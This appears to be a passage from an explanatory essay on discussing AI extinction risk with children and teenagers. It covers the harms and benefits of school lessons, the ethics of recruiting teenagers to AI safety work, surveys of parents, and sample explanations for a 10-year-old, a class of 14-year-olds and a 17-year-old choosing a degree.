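| Who hears the talk | Bad weeks it causes | Bad weeks it prevents | Net effect |
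|---|---|---|---|
| 8-year-olds, few of whom had heard of the danger | 100 pupils × 3 weeks = 300 | 20 pupils × 2 weeks = 40 | 260 more bad weeks |
| 14-year-olds, most of whom had heard of it | 40 × 3 = 120 | 80 × 2 = 160 | 40 fewer |
| The same 14-year-olds, but 5 of them take it very badly | 35 × 3 + 5 × 20 = 205 | 160 | 45 more |
| The same again, but a teacher notices those 5 and gets them help within 4 weeks | 35 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 125 | 160 | 35 fewer |

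A difference of only five pupils in 1,000 decides whether a lesson helps or harms overall, and follow-up makes a harmful lesson helpful again. A school considering such a lesson should therefore spend at least as much effort on noticing which pupils are struggling as on the slides. Because the margin is so small, nobody can know whether a lesson helps or harms without measuring its effects, and the AWARE trial showed that well-designed lessons can be slightly harmful.

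The table also measures only misery. Knowing about a serious danger may be valuable to a 16-year-old even if it makes her a little sadder, because she can take it into account when she votes, studies or argues with her friends. Someone who values that knowledge highly would accept some extra bad weeks for it, unless they thought the danger was imaginary.

### Recruiting teenagers to work on AI safety

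Some organisations want teenagers to consider working on AI risk. In 2022, the Atlas Fellowship offered selected high school students $50,000 scholarships and a summer programme, with money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. People who think AI could end humanity have a reason to look for talent early. Students choose their subjects at 16 or 17, and in the 2024 youth poll that TIME reported, nearly two-thirds of teenagers said they considered AI's effects when planning a career. Teenagers who are already making these choices may as well hear that they could work on AI risk.

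The objection is that recruiting is different from informing. A recruiter wants a particular answer, and a 16-year-old is less able than an adult to resist one who offers money, praise and a chance to save the world. Soares' Harvard talk gives some idea of how this might go, since the audience members who knew least about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimate of the risk. Icenogle and colleagues' results suggest that teenagers can think such an offer through if they have time, but may do badly if they have to decide at the end of an exciting week away from home.

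The case for recruiting teenagers to work on AI risk also depends on how soon the danger is expected. A 15-year-old today would normally finish a first degree in about 2033. If Coxon is right that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that student would graduate too late to help, and recruiters would do better to approach people who can start now. Early recruitment makes most sense if the danger will arrive slowly. The people with the most alarming forecasts therefore have the weakest case for taking those forecasts into schools, unless they want teenagers as campaigners, who don't need a degree.

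Critics of extinction warnings also recruit students. Ng, for instance, wants them to take up AI. On either side, a decent programme would introduce students to people who disagree with it, keep parents informed, and let a student change her mind without losing her scholarship. Cummings (2026), in *How to Talk to Young People About AI*, tells adults who give young people career advice to begin by reducing stress and encouraging them to follow their interests, which would be a good rule for recruiters too.

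### What parents and professionals do now

In early 2026, Gallup found that 59% of school students aged 14 and over had discussed AI with their parents. Of these, 83% had talked about how AI may affect the world in future, 79% about the risk of relying on it too much, 57% about its importance for careers and 51% about rules at home. So roughly half of all the students surveyed had talked with a parent about AI's future effects on the world. Some of those conversations may have been about extinction, but they could just as well have been about jobs or robots. Nobody has published newer figures since the September warnings.

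Professional bodies have mostly given advice about using AI, not about fearing it. The American Psychological Association's June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents called for AI tools that are safe for young people and warned against repeating the mistakes made with social media, according to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails* (2025). The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* points doctors to advice on discussing chatbots with "balanced neutrality". It also recommends a review that treats early childhood, middle childhood and adolescence separately and covers risks such as misinformation, loss of privacy and mistaking AI for a friend. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk to* (2026) suggests asking children how and why companies design AI products the way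 they do, and how the products make them feel.

Parents who want help with fear of extinction itself will find only opinion pieces, the most specific of which is by Bernard and McNall. They advise adults to ask first, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?", because the child's real fear is often smaller than the headline. They think saying "Don't worry about it" backfires because the child learns to take her worries elsewhere. This fits research on families with a seriously ill parent, but Bernard and McNall cite no studies, and McNall runs a company that supplies programmes of this kind to schools.

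It is also unwise to tell a child, as they suggest, that very clever people share her worry and have responded by slowing down and making more safety checks. In the same article, they report Coxon's accusation that the companies are racing towards superintelligence. If the companies never slow down, an adult who gives this answer will have given false reassurance, as British ministers did over beef.

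### One estimate for three listeners

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or leave humans permanently and severely disempowered, was 5%. Half of those who answered said 5% or less and half said 5% or more, but a teenager could easily misread the figure as meaning that 5% of experts expect extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. The survey is three years old, and anyone who uses it now should mention that.

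**A 10-year-old who asks if AI will kill everyone.** Her father first finds out what she has heard. Then he might tell her:

> "Some people who make AI are worried that one day it could get out of control and hurt everybody. Most of the scientists who were asked think that probably won't happen, but nobody knows for sure. Lots of grown-ups are trying to make it safe, and it isn't your job to fix it. You can ask me about it again whenever you like."

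He gives no number because she has nothing to decide, so "probably won't" tells her enough, though Ulph and colleagues' results suggest that she could understand a pie chart. He avoids "possibly" because children her age confuse it with "probably". The sentence about grown-ups is based on experiments with constructive news, in which talk of solutions made children feel a little better. The evidence for telling her that it isn't her job is weaker. It is mainly that some young people feel guilty about the climate. Everything he tells her is true, and he can add to it when she is older.

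**A class of 14-year-olds.** Their teacher has explained percentages and told them in advance what the lesson is about. She shows a circle with a thin slice shaded:

> "In 2023, researchers asked more than 2,700 AI experts how likely it is that AI will wipe out humanity or take away our control for good. Half of them said 5% (this slice) or less, and half said 5% or more. They disagreed a lot, and people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at predicting the future."

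The teacher gives the number because most of the class could find a worse one online, and because adults who read a figure with a clear range trusted its source almost as much as before. Using the circle with teenagers is an extrapolation from younger children. She then explains what people are doing about the risk and why some experts dismiss it. She leads the discussion herself, since Ebbinkhuijsen and colleagues' results are a reason not to leave frightened pupils to talk only to each other. She doesn't ask anyone to imagine dying. Afterwards she monitors the pupils she was already worried about, and the school checks on the whole year group some months later, because the harm in AWARE appeared late.

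**A 17-year-old choosing a degree.** She can have everything an adult would get, including the age of the survey and the share of researchers who said 10% or more. What she needs is help with using it:

> "If the risk is 10%, there's a 90% chance that you'll need a career you can live with. If the worst happens, your choice of degree won't matter. So it makes sense to choose for the future in which you're still here, unless you'd like to work on the risk itself."

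This argument doesn't depend much on whether the true figure, which nobody knows, is 1% or 20%. It would fail if she were nearly certain that the world had five years left. She might then reasonably prefer to travel, and her adviser would have to discuss that estimate before discussing the degree. The adviser should also keep jobs separate from extinction, since AI is much more likely to change her profession than to kill her. And if she wants to drop medicine because of something she read last night, Icenogle and colleagues' findings are a good reason to suggest that she wait until next month to decide.
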